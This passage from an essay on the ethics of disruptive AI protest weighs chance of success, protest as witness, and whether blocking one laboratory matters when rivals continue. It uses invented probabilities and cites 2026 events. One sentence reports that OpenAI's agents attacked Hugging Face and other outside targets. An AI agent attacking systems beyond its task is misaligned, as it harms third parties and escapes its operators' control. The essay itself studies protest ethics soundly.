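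An experienced bidder allows for the winner's curse by offering less than she thinks the item is worth. A protest group can similarly lower its estimate of how likely an action is to help. If it thinks a blockade is 55% likely to help, but a dozen groups with the same aim have studied the same evidence and decided against a blockade, the true figure is probably below 50%.

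## What chance of success means

The chance-of-success test requires a harmful act to have a reasonable prospect of achieving its aim, so the same blockade can look hopeless or promising depending on the aim. A blockade of Anthropic has almost no chance of ending AI development by itself, but it has a good chance of getting newspaper coverage. A group that thinks a blockade is 55% likely to help must therefore have some idea of what it would help achieve.

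### Why futile harm is wrong

Hurka gives the usual reason for the test, which is that the destruction in a hopeless war is "to no purpose". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence includes a case that applies the same point to individuals. A man who has been slowly poisoned has now swallowed a lethal dose, and there is no antidote, so killing the poisoner cannot save him. Some philosophers conclude that the poisoner is not liable to be killed in self-defence, even though she is guilty. On their view, a futile blockade would wrong even a reckless company. Others think that a guilty attacker loses her right against harm whether or not harming her does any good. They can still say that futile harm is wrong, but they need a reason other than that it wrongs the attacker.

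Nobody has fixed a number for a "reasonable" prospect. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes it to mean "not very low".

The relevant chance of success is the chance that the protest changes what would have happened without it. If Anthropic was already planning to put a warning on its products, a protester who demands one and gets it has achieved nothing.

### Victims with no hope

The test seems to rule out acts that most of us would admire. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Statman, a gang has surrounded Wayne's shelter and means to kill him. He could shoot one or two of them with his last bullets, but he would almost certainly still be killed. If defensive harm must have a reasonable chance of working, Wayne has to let them kill him. Statman thinks a theory with this result refutes itself.

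He solves the puzzle by arguing that Wayne, who cannot save his life, can still succeed at another aim, defending his honour, by fighting back. Bowen (2016), in *Necessity and Liability*, replies that honour cannot justify substantial unnecessary harm. He also asks why a victim should affirm her honour by hurting someone if a harmless gesture would do it as well. The same question applies to anyone who blocks a door mainly to express defiance, since a placard on the sidewalk might express it equally well.

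Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, defends the prevailing view that people may defend themselves even if they will probably fail. She argues that the requirement that states have a reasonable prospect of success in war rests on assumptions about political authority and responsibility that do not apply to a person defending herself. But she does set a minimum. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes her as saying that someone who does not believe his force can fend off the threat "to some extent" cannot call it self-defence.

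Some people also defend fighting hopeless wars. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts expected Kyiv to fall within a week, so Ukraine would have failed the test, according to Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* Yet most people think Ukraine was entitled to fight. Lang worries that the test makes resisting a bully less acceptable the bigger the bully is. Applied to AI, the test would rule out disruptive protest against a company that had become too rich to stop.

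Lang nevertheless thinks the test serves a purpose, because governments order soldiers to fight and should not waste their lives, and because wars also kill civilians. He concludes that no principle forbids a country like Ukraine from resisting, but that it must take the casualties into account.

These reasons for caution concern people who did not choose the fight. Elliot Callender chose to fast outside Anthropic and bears most of the harm himself, so a low chance of success counts against him about as little as it does against a cornered man who hits back at a bigger attacker. A person who blocks a road takes time from drivers who never joined the struggle, and needs a better chance of success to justify doing so. AI protesters also say they are acting for all of humanity, which puts them somewhere between Wayne and a government, though nobody has authorised them.

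### Six possible aims

McInerney explains in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion* that success in war normally means achieving the just cause. For people protesting against AI development, that would mean preventing a catastrophe, and hardly any single protest could have a reasonable prospect of doing so.

Avia Pasternak's test for riots is easier to pass. A riot must have a reasonable chance to "avert, or in the least ameliorate" the injustice behind it, as quoted in Carnes's *Privileged Citizens and the Right to Riot* (2024). Carnes gives the example of the American race riots of the 1960s, which led to the Kerner Report, which in turn led to changes in federal aid for inner cities. Public Discourse (2023) similarly argued that Ukraine had already succeeded by surviving. If partial success counts, protesters have to say how much they hope to achieve.

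People protesting against AI have pursued at least six aims, listed here roughly from the hardest to the easiest:

| Aim | Who can grant it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to AI development | Several governments, or every leading company | None |
| A law | A legislature, usually with a governor or president | Three state safety laws, no ban on superintelligence |
| A published warning | One company | Anthropic has warned investors, but has not met Callender's demand |
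| A meeting with a chief executive | One person | Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not answer Guido Reichstadter |
| Press coverage | Editors | Widespread |
| One changed mind | Anyone who stops to talk | Hard to verify |

Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the 2025 hunger strikes, UnHerd reports, though Google DeepMind did not respond either. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) reports that Callender says he has spoken to several Anthropic employees and found them sympathetic. The employees may already have been sympathetic before they spoke to him.

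Protesters sometimes choose an aim because they think they can achieve it. During his fast outside Google DeepMind, Michaël Trazzi asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly to halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. He told Dazed that he wanted something Hassabis "might actually do" in the next couple of weeks. Because the other companies were unlikely to agree, the promise would have required little of DeepMind and would probably not have stopped any development.

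A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a forum post about Reichstadter's fast, distinguished two ways such a protest might work. It might coerce the company, which the commenter ruled out, or attract public attention, which the commenter thought highly unlikely beyond people who already agreed. The press coverage suggests that the commenter underestimated the attention, although coverage alone does not show that any reader changed their mind. In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, a thread about another fast, the striker says he wants to reach the broader public, and someone defending him in a reply concedes that the fast will not change laboratory policy "by itself".

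### Callender's eight conditions

Callender's fast is bound to end, if only because he has set limits for his health, so its end would not show that it had succeeded. Only four of his eight conditions for stopping are demands.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fast has these chances of bringing about each demand:

- a warning on all Anthropic's products: 2%
- an executive order in California or Washington halting recursive self-improvement: 0.5%
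- a ratified treaty halting AI research: 0.1%
- a halt by Anthropic, with most of its money going to lobbying for a treaty: 0.01%

If these are independent, the chance that he wins at least one is

1 − (0.98 × 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.9999) ≈ 2.6%.

Most of that comes from the warning. A supporter who says the fast has a 2.6% chance of success cannot multiply that figure by the value of a treaty, because the chance of a treaty is only 0.1%.

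The warning might still do some good. InternetUA reports that Callender wants it to reach about 250 million users, far more people than read the risk factors in a share offering. But investors received a warning of existential risk and still bought the shares in record quantities.

### Passing by aiming low

If protesters can choose their own aim, they may seem able to pass the chance-of-success test by choosing an easy one. For example, someone who blocks a road in order to appear in the local paper will probably succeed.

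The trouble with this tactic is that an easy aim usually does less good, so it justifies less harm. Suppose a sit-in does 5 units of harm and might achieve any of three aims. The figures are again invented:

| Aim | Chance that the sit-in achieves it | Good if achieved | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt to AI development | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| A product warning | 1 in 50 | 100 | 2 |
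| A newspaper report | 4 in 5 | 1 | 0.8 |

Neither the newspaper report, which is by far the most likely result, nor the warning can justify the sit-in. If the sit-in is worth its harm, it is because of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and the protesters need a reason to believe that chance exists. They also have to subtract the chance that the sit-in makes a halt less likely.

Protesters should also be careful about adding the three results together. A newspaper report is valuable mainly because it might lead to a warning, a law or a halt. If they have already counted those outcomes, counting the report at full value would count some of the same good twice.

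Aiming low also makes last resort harder to satisfy, because a press conference can get into the paper without blocking anybody's way.

### A fixed threshold or a sliding scale

Whether the invented sit-in passes depends on the form of the test. Under a fixed threshold of, say, one in 100, protesters cannot count the halt, so the expected good is at most 2.8, which is less than the harm. Under a sliding scale, the chance of success that an act needs rises with the harm it does and falls as the good at stake grows. Protesters can then count the halt, and the expected good exceeds the harm.

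A fixed threshold for the chance of success gives absurd results when the harm is small. If 30 miners are stuck underground and breaking a farmer's fence would give rescuers a one-in-200 chance of reaching them in time, surely the rescuers may break it. This fits Jeff McMahan's argument in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that defenders should weigh the probability of success, and how complete the defence would be, against the expected harm.

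If high stakes can make up for a low chance of success, the stakes of extinction make up for almost any odds. One compromise would allow this trade-off for protests that do slight harm, such as a lost afternoon, but require a minimum chance of success for those that do grave harm. A sit-in would then not fail the test merely because it was unlikely to succeed. A group that wanted to barricade a data centre for months would need a real prospect of achieving something, however high it thought the stakes were.

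### One sit-in or the whole campaign

If 1,000 sit-ins together have a 5% chance of winning a law, each adds 0.005 percentage points on average. Under a threshold of 1%, the campaign passes but every sit-in fails, so the campaign is permissible but nobody may take part in it. Judging only the campaign would instead permit a thousandth sit-in that adds nothing to that chance, because the 999 before it are enough for the campaign to pass.

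Pasternak argues that rioters should consider whether the protest as a whole is likely to be permissible, and then whether their own actions are. A group planning a blockade could do the same.

Judging a protest's chance of success also requires deciding which campaign it belongs to. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts the climate movement, which agrees on slowing and reversing global warming, with the opposition to AI. It finds little cohesion between Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity. Stop AI therefore cannot judge a sit-in's chance of success by the prospects of everyone who dislikes AI, since the neighbours could get everything they want without affecting the race to superintelligence.

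One objection to Pasternak is that nobody who starts a riot can know who will join. The objection also applies to peaceful campaigns, since somebody has to start them too.

Waging Nonviolence (2025) cites as grounds for hope the teenager whose protest with a placard started a worldwide movement of schoolchildren. But other people have protested alone with placards and nobody joined them, and nobody could have known on the first day whether her protest would spread.

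The problem is much less serious when the first step is nearly harmless. Somebody holding a placard imposes almost nothing on anyone else, so she can start with poor odds and see who joins her. Davis reports that Callender had company by the second day of his fast. People who want to chain a door could first collect pledges that take effect only if, say, 100 people sign up. If too few do, the organisers learn that the blockade would be weak before anyone has lost time to it.

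### What past campaigns suggest

Activists who want evidence about the odds often turn to Chenoweth and Stephan. Oxford Political Review's *The Success Condition for Protests* summarises their study of 323 campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006:

| Type of campaign | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 57% | 20% |
| Violent | 25% | More than 60% |

Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success if it met its stated objective within about two years and had a discernible effect on the outcome. They classified a campaign as violent if it relied mainly on armed insurrection, so their nonviolent group includes the struggle against apartheid in South Africa and the first Palestinian intifada, both of which had violent wings.

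Chenoweth revisited the study in 2017 and found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had dropped steeply since 2010. But she notes that nonviolent campaigns that failed by her criteria often led to reforms later.

Even at its best, the 57% figure is weak evidence about a blockade of an AI company. Chenoweth and Stephan compared nonviolent campaigns with violent ones. A permitted march and a sit-in are both nonviolent, so their figures cannot be used to compare the two. The nonviolent campaigns also averaged more than 200,000 members, about 2,000 times the crowd outside Anthropic in November 2026. Protests that never grew into campaigns were left out of the study.

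Most of the campaigns also aimed to remove a government or end an occupation. Some won because members of the security forces changed sides, and a ruler whose soldiers stop obeying may fall within days. A frontier laboratory does not depend on soldiers. The nearest equivalent would be its researchers refusing to work, but its rivals could still carry on.

Some activists accept that the comparison is weak. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* recommends considering direct action if an existential threat looks more likely. But it warns, drawing on experience in the climate movement, that a "copy-and-paste method from one movement to another just doesn't work".

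## Protest as witness when success is unlikely

People sometimes think it right to protest even when they expect to fail. Philosophers call such a protest witness if its point is to testify to a wrong, or to refuse to stay silent about it, whatever the result. In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Edmund Flanigan gives the example of the White Rose, a group that handed out anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942. The Nazis killed several of its members and stayed in power, yet hardly anyone thinks the group should have kept quiet because its odds were poor. If protesters against AI development can also appeal to witness, they may not have to show that a blockade is likely to achieve anything.

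### Four arguments for witness

Bernard Boxill argued from self-respect in an article of 1976. As Flanigan (2023) recounts in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, Boxill observed that people protest their wrongs even when this "will bring no respite" and will get them hurt again. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who respect themselves want to be sure that they do.
2. Someone who always hides her objection to a wrong cannot be sure that she is only pretending to accept it.
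3. Protesting gives her evidence that she still believes in her own rights.
4. So she has a reason to protest even if the wrong goes on.

*Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (Crooked Timber, 2020) similarly argues that oppression can make people doubt that they are anyone's equal, so they may fight back to affirm that they are, even when there is no prospect of justice.

Thomas Hill argued in 1979 that we have a duty to dissociate ourselves from evil, and that someone who belongs to a group that does wrong and says nothing may share in the wrong. Catholic moral theologians have a similar concern about "material cooperation", which means contributing to a wrong without sharing its aim. They traditionally tolerated such cooperation when a person's responsibilities conflicted, and *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* tries to balance that tolerance with a call to take concrete steps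 against suffering.

Hill's argument applies best to people with ties to AI companies. Jacob Coxon dissociated himself from Anthropic by resigning, and a customer can do so by cancelling a subscription. A protester who has never worked for OpenAI or paid for its products has less to dissociate herself from, though she may feel implicated as a citizen whose government lets the company continue its work.

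The religious version is much older. In January 1661 the Quakers, then a new Christian movement in England, told King Charles II that they would not fight in any war for any cause. A Quaker who believes that God forbids something must refuse it openly and leave the result to God. Paullin's *Introduction to Non-Violence* describes how pacifists of many creeds joined in protest during the Second World War, each refusing in his own way to take part in the destruction.

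Later activists practised Quaker witness by sailing towards nuclear test sites. In 1958 Albert Bigelow, a former naval officer who had become a Quaker, set out to sail a small boat into an American test zone in the Pacific. In 1971 the group that became Greenpeace, whose founders included Quakers, sent a boat from Vancouver towards a test site in Alaska to "bear witness". Neither boat reached its destination, and the tests went ahead.

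Flanigan argues that protest is the fitting response to a wrong, as gratitude is to a kindness. A fitting response is more than permissible but less than a duty. The protest must be aimed at those responsible, and it must be adequate, meaning forceful enough for the wrong, without being excessive. In 1943 the residents of the Warsaw ghetto realised that the Nazis would kill them whether or not they fought. Flanigan thinks they were right to fight, because nothing milder would have been an adequate answer to extermination.

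The philosopher Amia Srinivasan makes a related point about anger, summarised in Oxford Political Review. She argues that anger can be apt because it responds to a real injustice, even if it does the angry person no good, and that having to suppress it for the sake of results is a further injustice. But being angry does not obstruct anyone, so to justify blocking a door, protesters also need Flanigan's claim that some wrongs call for a forceful act.

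### Witness and delayed success

Flanigan notes that famous protesters who failed have inspired people around the world. Inspiring people decades later is still a result, so a defense of their protests on that ground has to pass the chance-of-success test over a longer period, using the evidence available when they acted. If the White Rose pamphlets were witness, handing them out was right even if they would never inspire anyone.

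A protest meant to influence later generations cannot do so if AI causes human extinction, because there will be no later generations.

Boxill's argument is a borderline case, because knowing that you respect yourself is also a result, though one in your own mind. Flanigan objects that a protest aimed at some value may fail to produce it or even be counterproductive. In *How to Read a Riot*, Mouser (2024) argues that people facing certain defeat can still achieve "existential" success by reasserting their worth as persons. Almost any protest could then pass the chance-of-success test, but Mouser still requires protest to be necessary and proportionate.

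### What the AI protesters say

Wynd Kaufmyn, whom a jury convicted over the chained door at OpenAI, told Gazetteer SF before her trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences" and "just focused on getting the message out". Her willingness to accept punishment may be witness, but people who want to influence others also accept it, since a trial attracts attention. Getting a message out means trying to reach an audience. In a jail interview with Democracy Now!, she called the danger "something the world needs to be aware of" and urged people to learn what the companies' leaders are doing "and stop them".

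Kaufmyn was at least partly trying to influence people. Whether she was also bearing witness depends on what she would have done if she had known that nobody would listen. When Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at her press conference, she said that many people were probably watching the livestream, which suggests that the audience mattered to her. But she also complained that the chief executives know they are putting humanity at risk and "don't care about us". On Flanigan's view, that accusation of disregard would be worth making even if nobody acted on it. A protester can have both motives, and the White Rose presumably hoped to persuade some Germans too.

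David Krueger's complaint at the same press conference, that people are told they "have to lie down and take it", is closer to Boxill's argument. Elliot Callender's hunger strike looks more like an attempt to gain influence. One of his conditions for stopping is finding a better use for his time, which would be an odd reason to stop if he only wanted to avoid staying silent.

### Who pays for the message

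Witness explains why a person may take on hardship herself. Hunger strikers and people who wait for the police to arrest them show how seriously they take the danger by what they give up. It is harder to justify making a receptionist lose an afternoon so that a stranger can keep her self-respect or a clear conscience. The arguments from self-respect, dissociation and religion are mainly about the protester's own integrity, so they support fasting or accepting arrest much better than locking a door. The Stop AI members could have continued their protest on the sidewalk when the police offered it to them.

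Flanigan's argument offers more support for blocking the door, because it also concerns how protesters may treat the wrongdoer. If a neighbour rescued your child from a fire, a muttered "thanks" would express gratitude but not enough of it. Similarly, a placard may be too weak a response to a threat to everyone's life. Flanigan adds that victims need not take on heavy burdens to spare the people who wrong them. If Anthropic is wronging everyone, a protester need not starve herself to spare the company a few hours' disruption.

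This justification covers only harm to those responsible. Flanigan remarks that in the Detroit uprising of 1967 it mattered that people attacked shops in Detroit rather than across the river in Windsor, Ontario. Blocking a road would be fitting only if the drivers bore some responsibility for the danger from AI, and most of them bear little or none. A laboratory's entrance is a better target, but blocking it would obstruct cleaners and couriers as well as executives.

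Flanigan writes in the Blog of the APA that the requirement of adequacy also puts "upward pressure" on protest, so that the gravest wrongs may call for violence. This is worrying in the case of AI, because hardly any wrong could be graver than killing everyone. Someone who reasoned only from adequacy might decide that a sit-in was too mild, and evidence that violence backfires would not change his mind, because his argument does not depend on results.

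Flanigan sets some limits. A milder protest remains permissible, an excessive one is not fitting, and other moral considerations can override what is fitting. Uncertainty also limits which protests are fitting, because a fitting protest must respond to what the companies have done. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, they have exposed people to danger but have not killed them.

### Why the message needs harm

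Pasternak doubts that the argument from fittingness can justify harm at all. She thinks it has the same faults as the theory that the state punishes criminals to express public condemnation. When a crowd burns cars, it is unclear whether people are expressing rejection, anger, disgust or defiance, and why they have to express it by harming someone when they could shout. And if the harm is supposed to match the gravity of the wrong, the argument seems to become one for retribution, which should fall only on people who deserve it.

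The AI protesters can answer the complaint about unclear messages better than rioters can. Stop AI published its reasons before one of its sit-ins, and the crowd outside Anthropic in November 2026 had speakers. The meaning of blocking a door is also fairly obvious, since it interrupts the work the protesters want to stop. Still, Kaufmyn's interview from jail covered surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israel's use of AI in Gaza as well as human extinction, and someone who saw only the chain could not have known which of these the protest was about.

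It is harder to explain why the message required a blockade. Pasternak grants that a disapproving look is not enough when a colleague uses a racial slur, and that one might leave the room or report the colleague. Both responses are more forceful than a look, and neither obstructs a bystander. Fasting outside an office for 30 days is likewise more forceful than holding up a sign there. Defenders of a blockade have to show that only obstruction would be adequate, and the size of the danger is not enough to show that.

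One of Flanigan's examples helps answer the charge that protest unlikely to succeed is retribution. A boy kicks a bully in the shin, knowing that it will only enrage him. The boy doesn't think the bully deserves to suffer, because he knows the bully has a troubled home life. He kicks because he wants to refuse to submit, so his motive differs from a punisher's. But his kick hits the bully, whereas a blockade may well hold up someone who has done nothing wrong.

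Pasternak does give expression some weight. She believes that protesters' symbolic goals also benefit them and their communities. On that view, a gain in self-respect is one of a protest's benefits, and protesters have to weigh it against the harm like any other.

### Moral self-indulgence

A protester might go ahead with a blockade that she knows will not reduce the danger, so that she can say she did not stay silent. Critics might accuse her of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called moral self-indulgence, or caring more about her own integrity than about the people she is supposed to be acting for.

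Whether a protester who is unlikely to succeed is being self-indulgent depends on what she has in mind. Someone who weeps at a friend's funeral achieves nothing by it, but she isn't being self-indulgent if she is thinking about her friend rather than her own loyalty. A protester can be just as focused on the wrong she is protesting against.

That is a good reply if the protest has no effect on the danger, but not if the protest increases it. In the earlier example with invented figures, a blockade that was 60% likely to backfire lost 1.6 lives on average. One person's refusal to be silent is surely not worth more than somebody's life, especially if she could have spoken up without the blockade. Mouser accepts that protest might be wrong if the state would slaughter a neighbourhood in response.

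Witness matters more when a protest's expected benefit and expected damage roughly cancel out, because it is then the only thing the protesters can weigh against a few hours' obstruction.

### Whether a shared risk is already a wrong

Most of the classic examples of witness involve people who were already suffering a wrong, often one that singled them out. Flanigan discusses Frederick Douglass, who while enslaved resolved to resist a brutal "slave breaker" whatever happened. AI protesters mostly object to a catastrophe that has not happened and that would also kill the chief executives of AI companies. Sharing a danger with everyone else does not mark a person as inferior, so Boxill's argument does not apply well to them. The voyages against nuclear tests are a closer precedent because a nuclear war would also threaten nearly everyone, although fallout from the tests was already causing harm.

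The protesters can reply that imposing a risk on people without their consent is wrong in itself. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver with ten chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and she never finds out. Surely he has still wronged her. She had a 10% chance of dying, which is the low end of the range that Anthropic's chief executive has given for AI destroying humanity. But that estimate covers AI as a whole, so any one company's share of the risk is smaller.

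A recent argument about climate change supports this reply. In *Justifying Futile Climate Resistance*, Lai and Flanigan (2026) argue that if a climate disaster were inevitable, activists could no longer justify the burdens they impose by pointing to results, but their protest could still be a fitting response to "serious disregard for the lives of others". Kaufmyn accuses the AI companies of much the same disregard. But climate change is already harming people, so climate activists do not have to appeal to risk alone. Lai and Flanigan also hold that violent resistance can meet their conditions, while Stop AI is unwilling to endorse violence.

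The revolver example leaves out the great benefits people may gain from AI, since the sleeping woman gains nothing from the man's game. Careful driving also imposes a risk, but imposing a risk is wrong only if the risk is unjustified, which depends partly on how large it is.

The case for witness therefore depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. If it is 10%, the companies are plausibly wronging people by going ahead without public permission. If it were one in a million, each person's risk would be far smaller than the annual risk Americans accept on the roads, and there would be much less to protest against.

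Flanigan's argument about futile resistance also assumes that the victims have no way to prevent the wrong. AI protesters could lobby a new legislature in December 2026, an option the residents of the Warsaw ghetto did not have. Someone who expects superintelligence within months may think her situation is nearly as hopeless. But the more hopeless she says it is, the harder it is for her to argue that a blockade could work in time. If she instead defends the blockade as witness, she still has to explain why she needs to block a door to express her objection.

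## Whether obstructing one laboratory matters if others carry on

Someone who blocks a laboratory's door to reduce the danger, and not only to object to it, has to reckon with the other laboratories. Replaceability is the claim that if protesters hold one laboratory back, others will do the same work at about the same time. The blockade's marginal effect, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, may then be nothing. The objection runs:

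1. A blockade is justified only if it makes a catastrophe less likely.
2. It can do that only by delaying dangerous AI.
3. If protesters delay one laboratory, another will build the same system at about the same time.
4. So the blockade does not delay dangerous AI.
5. So it is not justified.

In a stronger form of the objection, the blockade does harm, because it hands the lead to a less careful company or to China.

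### How far one delay can move the date

Suppose that one laboratory would reach a dangerous capability g days before its nearest rival. Protesters delay it by d days, and nobody else changes pace. The leader now arrives d days late, but the rival still arrives g days after the leader's original date. The first arrival therefore moves by the smaller of the two numbers and no more:

delay to the first arrival = min(d, g).

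In a tie, g is zero, so delaying one laboratory by a whole year gains no time at all. With a 30-day lead, the result depends on the length of the delay:

| Delay to the leader | First arrival moves by | Who arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | The original leader |
| 30 days | 30 days | Both together |
| 90 days | 30 days | The rival, by 60 days |

If obstruction delays the leading company by less than its lead over its nearest rival, it gains time and the company stays in front. Any delay beyond that gains no more time and puts the rival ahead, so the stronger form of the objection applies only to long delays or close races.

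A single sit-in lasting two and a half hours would cause a delay, d, of only about a tenth of a day even if every researcher stopped work and every computer stopped training. In practice, work and training don't stop completely. Unless the race is almost exactly tied, the blockade's direct effect is therefore limited at least as much by its short duration as by competition from rival laboratories.

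The model assumes that rivals don't react. They might speed up by hiring the delayed company's researchers or renting computers it is not using. They might also slow down, because they have less to copy and less reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If slowing the leader slows everyone, the first arrival could be delayed by more than g.

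The model also covers only the first arrival, which is enough if the first superintelligence settles humanity's fate. If each laboratory poses a separate risk, however, closing one reduces the total risk even when the others carry on as before. For example, if four laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 18.5%. Closing one permanently lowers that to about 14.3%. This is a good reason to want fewer laboratories, but a blockade lasting an afternoon does not permanently close one.

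### How close the race is

Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly tied in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. ProPakistani reported that in June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's best model. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a different index, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second.

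A five-point lead represents about four months of average progress, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At the faster pace since June, it represents about two months. But OpenAI closed the gap in eight days because it already had a better model on the way. A lead in published scores is therefore a poor measure of g, and outsiders don't have a much better one, because companies delay releasing their strongest models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a given number of points now represents less time than it did before then.

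Amodei puts the usual gap higher. He wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

China is further behind. Its companies make the best models that anyone can download, which trail the best American models by some months. The lag depends partly on American policy. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

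The same formula works for groups of laboratories, with g as the group's lead over the nearest laboratory outside it:

| Who slows down | Nearest rival | Most that the first arrival can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | OpenAI | Almost nothing in a tie, otherwise weeks or a few months |
| Every American company | Chinese laboratories | Some months |
| Every company in the world | None | As long as the halt lasts |

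### A less careful rival

Whether it is bad to hand over the lead depends on who receives it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the leader arrives first and 12% if its rival does, and that 30 extra days of safety research would cut either figure by half a percentage point. If the leader is 30 days ahead, delaying it by just under 30 days lowers the risk to about 9.5%. Delaying it by 90 days raises the risk to 11.5%, because the rival arrives first, after only 30 extra days of research.

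No American company is clearly the careful one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, one of which is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside targets. But Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and he admits that similar, less severe incidents have happened there.

Stop AI can dismiss this form of the objection because, if nobody can ever control a superintelligence, it does not matter whether a careful or a careless company builds it first. The objection is harder to dismiss for protesters who believe only that nobody can control one yet, because they have reason to care which company is ahead when someone finds a method.

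Critics of any slowdown often raise the China version of this objection. Leavy (2026) makes it against Amodei's proposals in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, has drawn attention to the same worry. The objection has little force against a blockade of one American company, because the other American companies would still be ahead of China. It has much more force against a national halt, where the lead-and-delay model applies to countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei himself wrote in September that slowing down by more than the American lead would let Chinese projects "pull ahead".

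Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not obviously produce military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all these, he questions the assumption that the United States would still control it. Even on Amodei's view, a lead of some months leaves time for a pause of some months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

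### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but points out that someone equally capable would otherwise take the job. Many people feel that this is a poor excuse, though it is surprisingly hard to explain why. One answer is that we are responsible for what we do ourselves, whatever others would have done in our place, just as a hired killer is still to blame even if the client would otherwise have hired someone else.

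If that is right, Anthropic cannot defend building a dangerous system by pointing to OpenAI. But this reply about the company's conduct does not answer the objection, which is about the blockade's effects. Stopping the first killer does not save the victim if the second arrives an hour later. A protester who relies on Glover's point has rejected the objection's first premise and is defending the blockade as an act of witness, so they need a separate argument for why bearing witness justifies obstructing people.

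Courts have heard the same argument from coal companies. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), an Australian company argued that if it did not open a new mine in New South Wales, other mines would supply the coal, so refusing permission would not reduce emissions. Judge Brian Preston refused permission, partly because of the mine's effect on the climate. He found that the company had not shown that other mines would replace its coal, and he did not accept a hypothetical mine elsewhere as a reason to approve this one. Two years earlier, an American appeals court had rejected a federal agency's assumption that other coal would fully replace the output of new leases in Wyoming. If less coal is for sale, its price rises and people burn less of it. Courts in Queensland, however, had accepted the substitution argument for some mines.

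The point about prices denies the objection's third premise, since rivals may replace only part of what a company would have done. It is unclear how well this applies to AI. Chips are scarce, so when one laboratory stops buying them, another can buy them at once, and replacement is more complete than with coal. But AI laboratories, unlike coal mines, are racing each other. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior laboratory employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Removing one competitor might ease that pressure on the rest.

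Two differences limit what protesters can take from the coal cases. A refusal stops a mine for good, while a sit-in ends the same day. The burden of proof also differs, because the mining company was asking for permission to do harm, and Preston could therefore count against it its failure to prove that other mines would supply the coal instead. Protesters who block a door are themselves doing harm, so they need evidence that rivals would not do the laboratory's work instead.

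### One company as the stage

Most protesters would deny the second premise. They want a rule that binds every company, and they protest at one company to demand it. They don't expect to delay AI by keeping engineers out of an office. When four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960, their target was segregation, and they used the shop to make people look at it. It was therefore no objection to their protest that customers could eat at another segregated counter.

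If the blockade of Anthropic in November 2026 is understood as a push for a law that would also stop the company's rivals, it avoids the objection that they would carry on. But the blockade then has to persuade lawmakers more effectively than a permitted rally would. Under the lead-and-delay model, an American rule could still achieve only a limited amount without China.

Anyone who promises direct results also cannot give this reply. To deliver such results, Stop AI's repeated barricades would have to block every leading laboratory at once, because any laboratory left open would go on working.

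Elliot Callender makes both kinds of demand. The treaty he calls for would bind everyone. He also demands that Anthropic stop its own work and pay for lobbying, which combines the two kinds. The halt alone would leave OpenAI in front, and the lobbying is meant to address that. But a company that stops improving its models will soon have less revenue to spend on lobbying.

### Promises that depend on the others

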